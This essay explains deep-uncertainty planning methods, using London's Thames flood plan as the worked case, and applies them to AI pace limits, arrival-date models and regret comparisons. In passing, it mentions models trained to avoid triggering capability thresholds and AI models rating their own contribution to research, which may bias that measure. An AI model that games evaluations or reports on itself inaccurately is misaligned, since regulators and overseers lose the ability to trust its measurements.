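# Planning under deep uncertainty when developers and policies shape when dangerous AI capabilities arrive

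## Planning under deep uncertainty, and its assumption that the hazard is given

Decision making under deep uncertainty is a family of methods for choosing a policy when the parties have no forecast they all trust. Its main users are water managers, coastal engineers and climate planners, and much of the core work came from two research institutes, RAND in the United States and Deltares in the Netherlands. Analysts use these methods to look for plans that do acceptably across many possible futures, and for plans that people can change as they learn more.

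Planners built these methods around hazards that do not react to their plans. The sea, for example, rises at the same speed whether or not a city has a flood plan. The methods also look suited to dangerous AI capabilities, such as a model's ability to guide a novice through making a biological weapon, because experts disagree widely about the arrival date, when some developer will first have a model with such a capability. But that date depends on how much developers invest, what their rivals do, what forecasts people publish and what policies governments adopt. How much of the older methods still applies depends on where they assume that the hazard does not react.

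### Why planners stopped asking for one forecast

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, uses the term "deep uncertainty" for situations in which experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, the models that describe a system, the probabilities of its key variables, or the value of possible outcomes. Lempert, Lawrence and colleagues trace the history of the idea in *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* (2024).

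The Thames shows how deep uncertainty differs from ordinary risk. Engineers can use tide records to estimate the height of a storm tide that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of occurring in any given year. They can't use those records to determine the sea level in 2300, because it depends on emissions that governments have yet to decide and on how ice sheets behave. A study led by the Met Office and the University of Bristol, covered by Xinhua in *Half million more people in Britain could face flooding risks this century* (2026), projects a rise around Britain of 0.4 to 0.6 metres by 2100 and 1.2 to 1.8 metres by 2300. In its "reasonable worst-case scenario", with unstable ice sheets, the rise exceeds 15 metres by 2300.

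The older approach in policy analysis, which critics call predict-then-act, is to make a best estimate and then choose the policy that is optimal for it. Lempert and colleagues argue that when advice rests on a consensus prediction, advisers have a reason to understate what they do not know, and controversy over the policy gets worse. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, argues that predictions can often undermine trust and hinder good decisions. Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, adds that detailed regional climate projections are expensive and have large errors, and that planners who start from one tend to devise options for the futures it shows as likely. If the projection is overconfident, their list of options is already too narrow when they begin comparing them.

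The alternative is to seek agreement on an action without resolving the disagreement about the future. People with different models can still back the same plan if it does tolerably well under each of their models. Analysts have to find out case by case whether such a plan exists.

### Robust decision making, step by step

Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, describes RDM as a way to use computers to make better decisions, without promising better predictions. Analysts stress-test strategies against a very large number of plausible futures.

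Analysts begin with four lists. The first is of exogenous uncertainties, which are factors that affect the outcome but lie outside the planner's control. For a city on an estuary, these might be the rate of sea-level rise and the strength of future storms. Other people's choices may still affect such factors, as global emissions affect sea level. The policy levers are the actions the city can take, such as raising walls, building a barrier or restricting building on low ground. The relationships are the equations or simulation models used to calculate outcomes from the levers and uncertainties, such as a model of how far water spreads when it overtops a wall of a given height. The metrics are the outcomes people care about, such as cost, deaths and lost habitat. Analysts keep them separate because the parties may value them differently.

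A future consists of one value for each exogenous uncertainty, for example eight millimetres of sea-level rise a year and storms a tenth stronger than now. A computer generates hundreds or thousands of these combinations and runs every candidate plan through each one. Analysts need no probabilities at this stage because the futures serve as a test set, much as a bridge designer checks a structure against loads without first estimating how often each will occur.

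One common way to read the results is by regret, which is how much worse a plan does in a given future than the best plan for that future. If $V(p,f)$ is the value of plan $p$ in future $f$, then

$$\text{regret}(p,f) = \max_{p'} V(p',f) - V(p,f),$$

where the maximum runs over all the candidate plans. The table applies this to three ways of building a flood wall. The costs, in billions of pounds and including flood damage, are invented and purely illustrative; the regret stands in brackets after each cost.

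| Plan | Slow rise | Middling rise | Fast rise | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low wall | 2 (0) | 6 (1) | 14 (7) | 7 |
| High wall | 7 (5) | 7 (2) | 7 (0) | 5 |
| Low wall on wide foundations, with room to raise it | 3 (1) | 5 (0) | 8 (1) | 1 |

A planner sure of a slow rise would build the low wall, and one sure of a fast rise would build the high one. The wall on wide foundations is best only between these extremes, but it is never more than one billion worse than the best choice, so parties who disagree about how fast the sea will rise could all accept it.

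Analysts then look for the futures in which a plan fails. Helgeson explains the logic through a stylised example about Boston's reservoirs, which Brown and colleagues published in 2012. The plan under test is to leave the reservoirs as they are, and the standard is a 95 per cent chance of fully meeting demand in any year. Brown and colleagues modelled that chance as a function of average rainfall and temperature, then worked backwards to find the climates in which it drops below 95 per cent. On a chart of the two variables, a single diagonal line separates the climates that are too dry from those that are wet enough. Climate scientists are needed only after this step, and they have to judge only which side of the line the climate will fall on, instead of forecasting the whole climate of Massachusetts. Helgeson notes two drawbacks of this simplification. "Too dry" covers everything from a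 slight shortfall to a disaster, and a line drawn for one plan may suit another plan badly. RDM may involve a dozen uncertainties instead of two, so an algorithm searches the simulated runs for a few simple conditions that most of the failures share. Analysts call this scenario discovery.

Once planners know the conditions under which a plan fails, they revise it, perhaps by adding a pipeline that they will build if rainfall drops below a set level, and test it against the futures again. They stop when they are willing to accept the remaining failures. Helgeson observes that theorists who come to this applied literature often cannot find a decision rule in it. The omission is deliberate, since the aim is to inform a debate among people with different values.

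### Adaptive pathways on the Thames

An adaptive pathway is a planned sequence of actions with agreed conditions for switching from one to the next. Planners first work out the point at which each action stops being adequate. They then choose quantities to watch, called signposts, and give each a trigger, the value at which the next action starts. The trigger has to be reached before the current action stops being adequate, by at least the lead time, which is the years it takes to plan, approve and build the next one.

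London's flood defences are a much-cited example. The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, published the first Thames Estuary 2100 Plan with its partners in 2012. According to its review of the first ten years, *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), the defences protect 1.42 million people and £321 billion worth of homes. They consist of 330 kilometres of walls, embankments and gates, including the Thames Barrier, a set of movable gates across the river near Woolwich.

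Walls upstream of the barrier hold back ordinary high tides, and operators close the barrier against the higher ones. As the sea rises, they have to close it more often. The Agency puts the limit at an average of 50 closures a year, because more would leave too little time for maintenance and for ships. Beyond that limit, the upstream walls are no longer adequate. The barrier itself is no longer adequate when the one-in-a-thousand-year water level beside it exceeds 6.5 metres above Ordnance Datum, the British reference level for heights. The limit for the downstream defences is 5.24 metres at Southend, near the mouth of the estuary. Climate London's *An adaptation pathway in action* (2021) lists these limits and the responses to them. Engineers would raise the upstream walls twice, by half a metre each time, and the downstream defences by 0.3 or 0.6 metres and later by another 1 to 1.5 metres.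 They could improve the barrier, add flood storage on nearby land, build a new barrier, or build one with locks that can close on every high tide. According to notes to the same case (Climate London, 2021), the alternative pathways can accommodate more than four metres of sea-level rise. The whole plan would cost an estimated £16 billion, according to the IET's *Funding gap in crucial plan to protect London from flooding*, which is one reason not to build everything at once when the sea may rise slowly.

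The Agency uses sea-level projections to convert the water levels into dates. The 2012 plan had deadlines of 2040 for the first downstream raising, 2065 for the upstream walls, 2070 for upgrading or replacing the barrier and 2100 for a further upstream raising. Each review changes the dates but not the heights. The Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach* describes a check of the indicators every five years and an update of the plan every ten. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* lists the changes made in the first full update, in 2023. The deadline for the upstream walls came forward fifteen years, to 2050, and the choice of a barrier option moved from 2050 to 2040, although the chosen option still has to be working by 2070. The choice moved only because the Agency decided that planning, approval and construction needed thirty years,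 not the twenty it had allowed.

A trigger still depends on a forecast of sorts, because it has to allow for lead time. At Southend the sea rose by about 3.6 millimetres a year between 1990 and 2018, compared with an average of 1.4 millimetres a year since 1911. Over a thirty-year lead time, it would rise by about 11 centimetres at the recent rate, and by about 31 centimetres at the average pace of the highest official projection, which is 1.15 metres between 1990 and 2100. If storm tides rise in step with the average sea level, planners have to judge where to set the trigger for the barrier, somewhere between 11 and 31 centimetres below the point of failure.

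Signposts are also noisy. Operators closed the barrier 50 times between mid-2013 and mid-2014, yet the Agency still found no statistically significant upward trend in closures by 2020. A trigger based on a single year would have fired far too early, which is why the limit is an average. More recent news suggests the barrier may need replacing sooner than planned. The Financial Times reported in August 2026, citing unnamed officials, that heavy use had worn the barrier and hampered repairs, and that it might need replacing between 2050 and 2060. This account is second-hand, from 72news.ru's *Лондон решил досрочно возвести новую дамбу от наводнений*, and is not an official change to the plan. Moving the date in response to such evidence would be a normal part of following a pathway.

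### Where the hazard enters as given

Nothing the Agency publishes affects the tide. Publishing the figure of 50 closures did not change how fast the sea rose, and no third party gains by making high water come sooner.

Robust Decision Making (RDM) relies on this assumption in both its list of exogenous uncertainties and its definition of regret. Analysts test every plan against the same set of futures, and regret compares two plans within one future, so that future has to be the same whichever plan a city adopts. This holds for the rate of sea-level rise, which doesn't depend on the city's plan. If adopting a plan changes when the danger arrives, it is unclear what "the same future" means.

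The assumption is older than RDM. Helgeson notes that the models of formal decision theory carry implicit advice to set up a problem so that states of the world and acts are "probabilistically and causally independent". For example, a student who prefers leisure to work and takes "I pass" and "I fail" as the two states will find that not studying is better in both, and conclude that studying is pointless. The comparison within each state is correct, but the conclusion is wrong because studying affects whether the student passes.

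Emissions drive part of the rise in sea level, so flood hazard is endogenous (affected by choices) for the world's governments acting together, though not for one city, whose own emissions are too small a share to matter. The IPCC's first report, in 1990, already included three scenarios in which policy lowered emissions, alongside one of business as usual. RDM can also treat the hazard as endogenous. Lempert's 2019 chapter uses it to design a mix of carbon taxes and technology subsidies, and Costa Rica used it to evaluate its pledge under the Paris Agreement. In such work, analysts can move the hazard from the list of exogenous uncertainties to the relationships, where they model how policy changes it. Many applications take the hazard as given, but the method does not require this. Moving the hazard does require a usable account of how it responds to policy. Climate science supplies a good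 part of that account for emissions and warming. For AI, the counterpart is the response function, the rule for how the arrival date or other actors' behaviour changes when a plan is adopted, and people disagree about that rule.

Flood walls can also change what a flood would destroy. People feel safe building on land behind a new wall, so the rare flood that overtops the wall does more damage than it would have done before. Geographers call this the levee effect. It increases exposure (the people and property in harm's way) but does not change the hazard (the height and frequency of the water). In the area covered by the Thames plan, the population grew by 14 per cent and the number of homes by 17 per cent between 2009 and the 2021 review. This growth is consistent with a levee effect but is not evidence of one, because the Agency does not attribute it to the defences and London has many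 other reasons to grow.

The closure count is a subtler case. Operators also close the barrier to relieve river flooding in west London, and as a precaution when they are unsure how high a tide will be. The Agency proposes to phase out the first practice by 2035, and it assumes that by 2040 its tide forecasts will be accurate to within 0.2 metres. Both changes would delay the year in which closures reach 50. The planner can thus move its own signpost, and the deadline attached to it, without any change in the sea.

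### How choices move the arrival of an AI capability

With AI, the choices of developers and policymakers affect the hazard itself. Developers influence when dangerous capabilities arrive through how much they invest and what fraction of their computing power they spend on making models more capable. When one developer or country slows, its rivals may slow too, carry on or speed up, so the effect of a pace limit (any rule meant to delay the development of models above a specified capability) depends partly on people the rule may not bind. A published trigger, such as a test score at which strict controls begin, can lead developers to speed up, slow down or train models to avoid triggering it, before any model reaches that score. A forecast of early arrival can help bring it about by attracting investment, or prevent it by prompting restrictions. Some plans come from developers, who choose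 the triggers and also train the models that will set them off.

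## What sets the date a dangerous capability arrives

Developers make models more capable by spending computing power on research, including training larger models and running experiments to find better methods. The date a dangerous capability arrives therefore depends on how much computing power a developer has, what share of it goes to research, and how much progress that research brings. Limits on the pace of AI development work by changing one or more of these quantities. In 2026 economists published mathematical models that convert such a change into months of delay. Their numbers are illustrative, but the equations show why some limits would delay a capability less than one might expect.

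### From research share to arrival date

The economist Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the stretch between two milestones. It begins with the Automated Coder, an AI that fully automates software engineering, and ends with an AI that outperforms the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Both milestones come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals that this forecasting group published in August 2026. Capability, written $F$, runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, and grows at the rate

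$$\dot F = \phi(F)\,(xK)^{\varepsilon}.$$

Here $K$ is the developer's total computing power and $x$ is the research share, so $xK$ is the computing power that goes into making models more capable. Research productivity, $\phi(F)$, rises with capability because researchers use their own models as assistants. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) makes it ten times higher at the end than at the start. The exponent $\varepsilon$ is the elasticity, which measures how strongly the pace responds to research computing power. Gan sets it to one half, so a developer needs four times the research computing power to double its pace, and halving the research share cuts the pace to $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 71 per cent, of what it was.

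Gan assumes that computing power, $K$, doubles every six months whatever the developer or the regulator does. At "full speed", with no regulation and half of all computing power going to research, the whole stretch takes 18 months. That figure is a judgement from the AI Futures Project's worked example, and Gan assumed the elasticity and the growth rate, so every date that follows is illustrative.

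To get an arrival date, Gan divides both sides of the equation by $\phi(F)$ and adds up from start to finish. The left side becomes the total amount of research that separates the two milestones, which is the same whatever share the developer chooses. The right side is the research that the developer has done by a given month. The full-speed path, with share $x_0$ and duration $T_0$, shows how large the total is. For any other constant share $x$, the arrival date is then

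$$T(x) = \frac{1}{\gamma}\,\ln\!\left[\,1 + \left(e^{\gamma T_0} - 1\right)\,(x_0/x)^{\varepsilon}\,\right],$$

where $\gamma$ is the growth rate of research capacity, $(xK)^{\varepsilon}$. With an elasticity of one half, research capacity doubles every twelve months, half as fast as computing power.

Suppose the developer cuts its research share from 50 to 25 per cent. At full speed, research capacity after 18 months is $2^{1.5}$, or 2.83, times its starting level, and subtracting 1 leaves 1.83. Halving the share multiplies this by $\sqrt{2}$, which gives 2.59, and adding the 1 back gives 3.59. Research capacity takes 22.1 months to reach 3.59 times its starting level, so halving the share delays the capability by only about four months.

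Two features of the equation shorten the delay, and either alone would produce much of the reduction. The table gives the arrival date, in months, for a developer with a 25 per cent share and a full-speed time of 18 months. Gan published only the bottom right figure, and the others follow from the same formula.

| | Computing power constant | Computing power doubles every six months |
|---|---|---|
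| Pace proportional to research computing power ($\varepsilon = 1$) | 36 | 23.4 |
| Pace rises with its square root ($\varepsilon = 1/2$) | 25.5 | 22.1 |

Without these two features, halving the research share would double the time to arrival. Growth in computing power matters more, because a slower developer does its later research with more computing power. At 22.1 months the developer has about 60 per cent more than it had at 18. The same effects limit how much a developer gains by rushing. Raising the research share to 95 per cent brings arrival forward only to 14.6 months, and at around 50 per cent, one extra percentage point brings it forward by about three days. Long delays require extreme cuts to the share. In Gan's calibration, arrival takes 69 months at a research share of 0.06 per cent.

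A temporary pause also loses much of its effect if computing power keeps growing. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) shows that a developer that starts a year late has four times the computing power, so it can retrace the full-speed path using one eighth of that power instead of one half and reach every milestone twelve months late. If it went back to using half, the formula above implies that it would finish about 11 months after restarting, or 23 months from the beginning. A twelve-month pause would then delay the final milestone by only about five months, unless the rule also limited research after the pause.

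The arrival formula no longer contains research productivity $\phi$, so someone who knows the full-speed date, the elasticity and the growth of computing power can calculate the delay from a cut in the research share without knowing how much AI speeds up research. This helps planners because experts disagree about that speedup, but they also disagree about the full-speed date, which depends on it. The starting research share of 50 per cent is also uncertain. Gan notes that in one frontier developer's 2026 accounts, at least 73 per cent of spending on computing power is for uses other than serving paying customers, though some of that goes to safety work and other internal uses.

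### The revenue loop

Better models help developers attract customers and investors, whose money buys the chips and data centres used to make the next models better. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) describes this loop and treats it as self-evident that it already operates inside individual companies. The paper adds that most of developers' spending is funded by investors who expect future returns, not by current revenue. Investors can therefore speed up or slow down the loop before any new product reaches customers.

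Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, built a model in which investment is endogenous. It is an integrated assessment model, the type that climate economists use to join the economy and the climate in one calculation. In *GATE* (2025), spending buys computing power and pays for research into better chips and software. The computing power automates tasks, automation raises economic output, and part of the output goes back into AI. Software efficiency $S$, the useful work that each unit of computing power does, grows at the rate

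$$\frac{\dot S}{S} = \theta\, S^{-\beta} I^{\lambda},$$

where $I$ is spending on software research, $\theta$ is its baseline effectiveness and $\lambda$ measures how much extra spending helps. A positive $\beta$ means that improvements get harder to find as software gets better. Chips follow an equation of the same form, but better software makes all existing computing power more useful, while better chips help only with new purchases. Buying computing power quickly costs more per unit, because factories and supply chains take time to expand.

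In Epoch AI's *GATE* model (2025), a single imaginary planner chooses how much to invest to maximise the value of everyone's consumption over time. According to the model's announcement, investment in computing power in the simulations may exceed 10 per cent of world output, and it comes before AI produces much of value, because automating work sooner is worth so much. In a later essay, Epoch AI reports that the planner's optimal investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, and contrasts it with OpenAI's $500 billion Stargate project.

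Real investors spend far less than that figure because they are unsure whether the technology will work, compete with one another, and capture only part of the benefit. Epoch AI added optional settings for uncertainty and for benefits that investors do not capture, and both reduce investment in the model. Epoch AI says in its documentation that the results are conditional forecasts, not its own view of the future, and that the quantities are much less reliable than the qualitative patterns. In one such pattern, investors who expect AI to be valuable spend more now, which brings the arrival date forward.

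Politics can raise or lower investment. Berg and Ho (2025) estimate in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* that a national project could bring growth in computing power forward by two years. In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress made such a project its top recommendation. But local opposition helped to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to a count by *The Economist* that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

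No one knows how investors would react to a pace limit. A rule that forced developers to serve more customers might raise their revenue and let them buy chips faster. It would also postpone the better models that investors are paying for, which might lead them to invest less. In the earlier example, the developer cuts its research share to 25 per cent and Gan's equation gives an arrival time of about 22 months. If investors responded by slowing the growth of computing power, so that it doubled every twelve months, arrival would take about 29 months. If computing power doubled every five months, arrival would take about 20. These growth rates are invented, but the nine-month range is more than twice the delay in Gan's published case. An analyst who assumes that computing power grows at the same rate under any policy leaves out what could be the most important part of the response function.

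### The research loop

Better models also help developers build the next ones. In Gan's equation, $\phi(F)$ represents this effect, which makes progress much faster towards the end. At full speed, a developer takes about 15 months to cover the first half of the capability scale and only three to cover the second. People who expect dangerous capabilities to arrive very suddenly usually think this feedback loop is strong, or soon will be.

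Cunningham and colleagues tried to find the point of "self-sustaining acceleration", at which AI progress would keep accelerating even if developers hired no more people and bought no more computing power. They track capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher on the index than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.7.

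Cunningham and colleagues trace one round of the feedback loop. Suppose developers find algorithms that are 1 per cent more efficient. In past data, that corresponds to about 0.065 points on the index. If each point makes research 15 per cent more productive, 0.065 points make it about 1 per cent more productive. They estimate that 1 per cent more research effort yields roughly 1 per cent more efficient algorithms, so the next round starts with a gain of about the same size. If each point raises productivity by more than 15 per cent, the gains grow with each round, and if it raises productivity by less, they fade unless developers add people or chips.

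Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure is about 9 per cent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. By April 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would put the true number further below the threshold. They also think the effect has been growing, so they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

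The threshold is as uncertain as the estimate. To calculate it, Cunningham and colleagues assumed that algorithms become three times as efficient each year and that research effort also triples. They also list an estimate of tenfold a year, which covers improvements at every stage of building a model. Using tenfold in their formula, with the same growth in research effort, lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent estimate. If research effort has grown faster than they assumed, the threshold rises. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to running its own coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months, which suggests that research effort has grown faster. We therefore can't tell from this calculation whether the loop already sustains itself.

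Computing power for experiments will also limit progress if AI researchers can think of ideas faster than developers can test them. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research computing power in 2024 for experiments and only 10 per cent for final training runs. If experiments are the bottleneck, a pace limit that restricted research computing power would cause a longer delay than it would if clever ideas could replace experiments.

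The loop may speed up some capabilities and not others. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as optimising code, from broad ones that matter across the economy. A computer can quickly check whether code runs faster, so models may improve at this well before they improve at tasks that need scarce data or slow physical tests. It is therefore risky to use progress in one dangerous capability to predict when another will arrive. For example, faster AI research could bring forward the date when models can find software vulnerabilities by more than the date when they can guide someone through laboratory work.

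Most of the evidence on the research loop comes from the companies whose research it describes. Besides its survey of engineers, Anthropic has reported that lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, though more lines do not necessarily mean more progress. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, surveyed a wider group of technical workers, who reported productivity gains of between 1.4 and 2 times, but they too were judging their own productivity.

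Anthropic also publishes an index of how much of its AI research and development its own models lead. In September 2026 it reported that Claude led 26 per cent of this work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February, though it had found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress. These findings are compatible, because if AI did 26 per cent of the work, measured by time, instantly and the rest took as long as before, the whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast. Claude models made the ratings behind the index, so any bias in how they judge their own contribution would carry over to the result.

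Outsiders have little to check these figures against. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues at RAND (2026) regard automation of AI research as the most relevant leading indicator of sudden capability gains. They argue that developers are best placed to measure it but may hesitate to share the results because of competition and fear of regulation. They suggest that planners revise any assumption of slow progress if AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research. That would make automation a signpost with a trigger of 50 per cent, but planners could use it only if developers measured automation in the same way and let someone else check the results. Cunningham and colleagues ask developers to publish their spending on researchers, experiments and running models for research, which would let outsiders estimate the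 strength of the loop.

### Four ways to limit the pace

The AI Futures Project proposes four pace limits for American developers. Each acts on a different part of AI development, so they change the arrival date differently.

The simplest policy for delaying a dangerous capability is a temporary pause on improving the most advanced models. A government could enforce it by requiring developers to use all their computing power for external inference, which means running existing models for outside customers. The AI Futures Project sees the pause as a stopgap while regulators prepare something better. It warns that companies might stockpile data for later training and that human engineers would go on making models cheaper to run. Both would shorten the delay once training resumed.

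Compute floors set a minimum share of computing power for particular uses. The AI Futures Project's example requires 70 per cent for external inference and 25 per cent for safety research, which leaves 5 per cent for making models more capable. Developers would have to publish the code and results of their safety research, so a developer that disguised capability research as safety work would fund it alone but share the benefits with its competitors. The AI Futures Project still assumes that some safety research would improve capabilities, equivalent to spending as much as another 5 per cent of computing power on capability research, so its calculation uses an effective share of 10 per cent.

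Under Gan's formula, which is a different model from the one the AI Futures Project used, a developer that dropped from a 50 per cent research share to 10 per cent would reach the final milestone in about 28 months instead of 18. With no leak from safety research, the share would be 5 per cent and arrival would take about 33 months. In this illustration, the leak cuts the delay from the floors from about 15 months to 10. How well auditors can tell safety research from capability research therefore has a large effect on the date.

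A constant floor causes most of its delay early. In Gan's model with a 10 per cent share, about nine of the ten months of delay come in the first half of the capability scale, and the second half takes less than a month longer than at full speed. The AI Futures Project finds the same pattern in its own model and considers it a weakness, because it thinks extra time is more valuable when models are more capable. Whether extra time at any level makes people safer is a separate question.

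The third option is a lag on the models that developers use for research. In the AI Futures Project's example, developers could conduct AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. This weakens the research loop without reducing computing power. On Gan's full-speed path, the lag's effect grows over time. At month nine, the newest model makes research about one and a half times as productive as the Automated Coder did at the start, so the lag would send researchers back to the Automated Coder and cut productivity by about a third. At month 18, the newest model makes research ten times as productive, but researchers would be limited to the month-nine model. Accordingly, in the AI Futures Project's model, progress under the lag is faster than under the floors at low levels of capability and slower at high ones.

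The lag also has more effect if the research loop is strong. If AI hardly speeds up research, an older model does nearly as well and the arrival date barely moves. The AI Futures Project suggests that sceptics of rapid self-improvement could therefore accept the rule, since they would expect to lose little by it. Robust decision making is designed to find this kind of agreement. Floors work whether the loop is strong or weak, but their effect depends heavily on the elasticity and on the growth of computing power. The AI Futures Project recommends choosing either the floors or the lag, although a developer subject to the lag could also have to meet the safety floor.

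The last option caps risk directly. Independent assessors with employee-level access would estimate how much existential risk a company's work creates, and the government might require that risk to stay below, for example, 1 per cent a month. The AI Futures Project considers this the best regime if regulators could run it well, because developers could go faster when they had shown that it was safe. The arrival date would depend on how quickly safety research progressed and how strictly the assessors judged it, so it would be harder to forecast than under a pause, a floor or a lag.

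Regulators could correct for some of this uncertainty over time. The AI Futures Project recommends that the government measure the capability of companies' internal models and adjust the floors if progress is faster or slower than intended. Regulators would then not need to know the elasticity in advance, but they would need measurements that are hard for developers to distort, because developers would have a reason to do so.

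According to the AI Futures Project, limits that begin before the Automated Coder arrives delay its arrival, but they lengthen the period after it by less than limits that begin when it arrives. The project's members disagree about whether to impose strict limits immediately, partly because they expect the Automated Coder at different times. They all favour testing moderate limits now, so that regulators learn how to run them.

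### Forecasts that assume a policy

AI Futures Project team members' median estimates for the arrival of the Automated Coder range from 2027 to 2030. The project estimates that the final milestone would follow 18 months later if development continued at full speed. Gan defines full speed as the usual division of computing power with no regulation, so the 18 months are a forecast for one policy, in which governments do nothing and developers keep dividing their computing power as they do now.

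Many arrival forecasts depend on assumptions about how governments, investors and developers will behave, and forecasters do not always state them. Some forecasters assume progress will be as fast as is technically feasible, while others estimate what will actually happen. One forecaster might assume full speed and name 2028 for a dangerous capability. Another might agree with every technical detail but name 2030 because she expects governments to impose a two-year slowdown. A planner who averaged the two dates and then added the delay from a proposed pace limit would count part of that slowdown twice.

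Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasters answer conditional questions, such as how their dates would change under different levels of investment or different diplomatic agreements. They point out that a policymaker who knows an event has a 20 per cent chance still knows little about whether a given action would change that chance. A forecast date for each policy under consideration would give planners the response function they need. To produce these dates, forecasters would have to state their views on the elasticity, the growth of computing power and the reactions of investors, which they can leave unstated when they give a single date.

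## Comparing plans when each plan changes the date

Regret compares plans within one future, so an analyst who wants to use it for a dangerous AI capability first has to decide what a future contains. The obvious choice is to include the arrival date, as flood planners include the rate of sea-level rise. Let $t$ be the year of arrival, and let $L(p,t)$ be the total loss if the planner adopts plan $p$ and the capability arrives in year $t$. Written in losses, regret is

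$$\text{regret}(p,t) = L(p,t) - \min_{p'} L(p',t).$$

The same $t$ appears in both terms. That is correct for plans that don't change the date, such as stockpiling vaccines or training inspectors. But a pace limit is meant to change $t$, so it is unclear how to score it in the future "arrival in year 2". If the analyst holds the date at year 2, the limit has drawbacks but no benefit. If the analyst lets the date move to year 4, the limit's loss and the other plans' losses come from different futures, so the difference between them is no longer regret.

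Analysts can easily make the first mistake without noticing, because their software runs every plan through the same list of futures. In each future, a plan with a pace limit has the same arrival date as the same plan without one but costs more, so it loses whichever futures are listed and however many there are. Helgeson's student makes the same error in concluding that studying is pointless.

### Moving the date into the relationships

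As with carbon taxes and warming, the repair is to move the hazard to RDM's list of relationships. The analyst replaces the arrival date with two items. One is the baseline date $b$, the year in which the capability would arrive if the planner adopted nothing that moved it. The other is the response function $\rho$, which gives the number of years by which each plan moves the date. Under plan $p$ the capability arrives in year $b + \rho(p)$, and regret becomes

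$$\text{regret}(p;b,\rho) = L\big(p,\,b+\rho(p)\big) - \min_{p'} L\big(p',\,b+\rho(p')\big).$$

A future is now a pair, $b$ and $\rho$, and neither depends on the plan chosen. The analyst can again run every plan through the same futures, and each plan has its own arrival date in each future. The response function can be a single number of months, or it can come from a model such as Gan's, in which case the elasticity and the growth of computing power are uncertain. Either way, experts may disagree about it.

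### An example with three plans

The following example and its numbers are invented for illustration. A dangerous capability will arrive in year 2 or year 6 if nobody tries to change the date. Society can build defences against it, and each year that the capability exists without them causes a loss of 20 units. Plan A builds the defences at ordinary speed and finishes in year 4 at no extra cost. Plan B spends 15 units to finish in year 2. Plan C adds a pace limit to plan A. It costs 5 units and also finishes the defences in year 4.

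The table gives each plan's loss, with its regret in brackets.

| Baseline date | Effect of the limit on the date | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 2 | None | 40 (25) | 15 (0) | 45 (30) |
| Year 2 | Two years later | 40 (35) | 15 (10) | 5 (0) |
| Year 2 | One year later | 40 (25) | 15 (0) | 25 (10) |
| Year 2 | One year sooner | 40 (25) | 15 (0) | 65 (50) |
| Year 6 | Any of these | 0 (0) | 15 (15) | 5 (5) |

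The "one year sooner" row describes a race, in which rivals speed up because one country or developer has slowed down. The choice of plan depends on which rows the analyst includes:

| Futures included | Worst regret, A | Worst regret, B | Worst regret, C | Plan with the smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The limit has no effect on the date | 25 | 15 | 30 | B |
| The limit delays arrival by one or two years | 35 | 15 | 10 | C |
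| The limit delays arrival by one or two years, or starts a race | 35 | 15 | 50 | B |

Every row uses the same two baseline dates, so experts disagree equally in each row about when the capability will arrive. Only the assumed response to the limit changes, and it reverses the choice of plan twice. A planner who spent the whole research budget on better forecasts of the baseline date could still pick the wrong plan.

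Even without a race, Plan C can have a higher worst-case regret than Plan B. If the baseline date is year 2, C's loss is 45, reduced by 20 for each year the limit delays arrival, up to two years. Its regret is therefore below B's worst regret of 15 only if the delay is longer than nine months. In Gan's illustrative calibration, halving the research share would delay arrival by much less than nine months, and cutting it to 10 per cent would delay it by slightly more.

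A real analysis would use many baseline dates and many possible delays, then look for the conditions under which each plan fails. In this example, the condition for plan C is simple. Suppose the baseline date can be anything from year 2 to year 6 and the limit never brings it forward. Then plan C's regret exceeds 15 if and only if the capability arrives less than two years and nine months from now with the limit in force. Because only the sum of the baseline date and the delay matters, someone who expects a late baseline date and a weak limit can agree on plan C with someone who expects an early baseline date and a strong limit.

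Plan A's worst regret rises from 25 to 35 in the second round, although plan A has not changed. Regret measures each plan against the best alternative, and a limit that works is a better alternative than B. A plan's regret therefore depends on which other plans are considered. If analysts leave pace limits off the list of candidate plans, every other plan will look better than it is.

Under the worst-regret rule, a single future can also determine which plan is chosen, however unlikely that future is. Suppose that the two baseline dates are equally likely, and that the limit delays arrival by two years unless it starts a race. The average loss is 20 for plan A and 15 for plan B. For plan C it is 5 plus 30 times the probability of a race, so C has the lowest average loss as long as that probability is below one third. Under the worst-regret rule, however, the limit loses if the list of futures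 includes a race and wins if it doesn't, so opponents and supporters can each get the result they want by changing the list. It would be more useful for them to debate how likely a race would have to be before C stopped being worthwhile.

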